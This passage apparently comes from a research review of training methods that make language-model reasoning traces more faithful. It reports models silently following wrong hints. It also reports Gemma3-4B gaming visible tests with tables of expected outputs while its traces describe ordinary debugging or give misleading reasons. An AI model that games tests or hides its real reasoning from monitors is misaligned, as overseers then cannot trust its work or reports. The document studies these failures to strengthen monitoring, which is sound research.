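In one experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could do fairly well by following it. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom included them in its traces. All four changes to the training made the guess appear in the trace much more often.

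Jia and colleagues then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. They compared the two shifts, $K_{\text{trace}}$ and $K_{\text{prompt}}$, with

$$\frac{|K_{\text{trace}}| - |K_{\text{prompt}}|}{|K_{\text{trace}}| + |K_{\text{prompt}}|}$$

which is 1 if only the trace matters and −1 if only the prompt does. Ordinary training made this figure increasingly negative. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, it stayed near zero or above, while FACT gave a less consistent improvement. This is a causal test that was not part of the reward, and it favours the changed updates.

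#### Visible shortcuts

The changes did much less to stop the shortcuts. In another experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. With every method, it learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Nearly all its solutions eventually passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described normal debugging and almost never mentioned the table. With update mask, FACT and especially CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared in the trace, but gradient mask didn't help. A separate language-model judge also found that CoT Gradient's traces were the most open about the cheating. The main pattern held for a model with 12 billion parameters.

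In the third experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems without hints, and wrong hints were added only at test time. CoT Gradient and ordinary training gave similar accuracy without hints, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its trace included the hint's value about 90% of the time. For the ordinary model, that rate fell during training.

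Visible shortcuts help someone monitoring the model, who could reject a program on seeing the table in the trace. But a trace can show what the model is about to submit and still give a misleading reason for it, as in the printed code example. There, the CoT Gradient trace starts with a complaint that the program doesn't handle empty input, then includes the table as part of a "corrected version".

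The arithmetic test has a related limit. It counts a guess as mentioned if its value appears anywhere in the trace, so a model that followed the guess would count as mentioning it just by writing its final answer in the trace. Changing that number in the trace would probably change the final answer. The trace would then have a causal effect, but mostly because it already contained the answer, as in circular support.

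### Which training signals have evidence behind them

Crediting individual sentences or steps has the best evidence for improving source faithfulness. Human raters and a judge not used in training both found gains from Authored-Sentence Credit. FaithRL reports a larger gain from a similar idea, but measured it while monitoring its own training, and its other checks gave mixed results. Scoring a whole answer for support seems to help train Proof-of-Use to answer correctly, which is a good reason to use it, though not the one its name suggests. The VERITAS information-to-thought reward is promising but needs to be tested with a new judge, which would take little effort with the existing models.

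Only the changed updates have passed a causal test of process faithfulness, and only on small models working without documents or citations. Rewarding models for reacting to altered evidence targets the right property, but the only properly controlled experiment found no gain. A direct test of Proof-of-Use would start several training runs from the same agent, already trained by imitation, and use the evidence-sensitive reward in half of them. Researchers would then change one fact in the passages each agent cites, keep the topic the same, and count how often the agent's answer changes to match.
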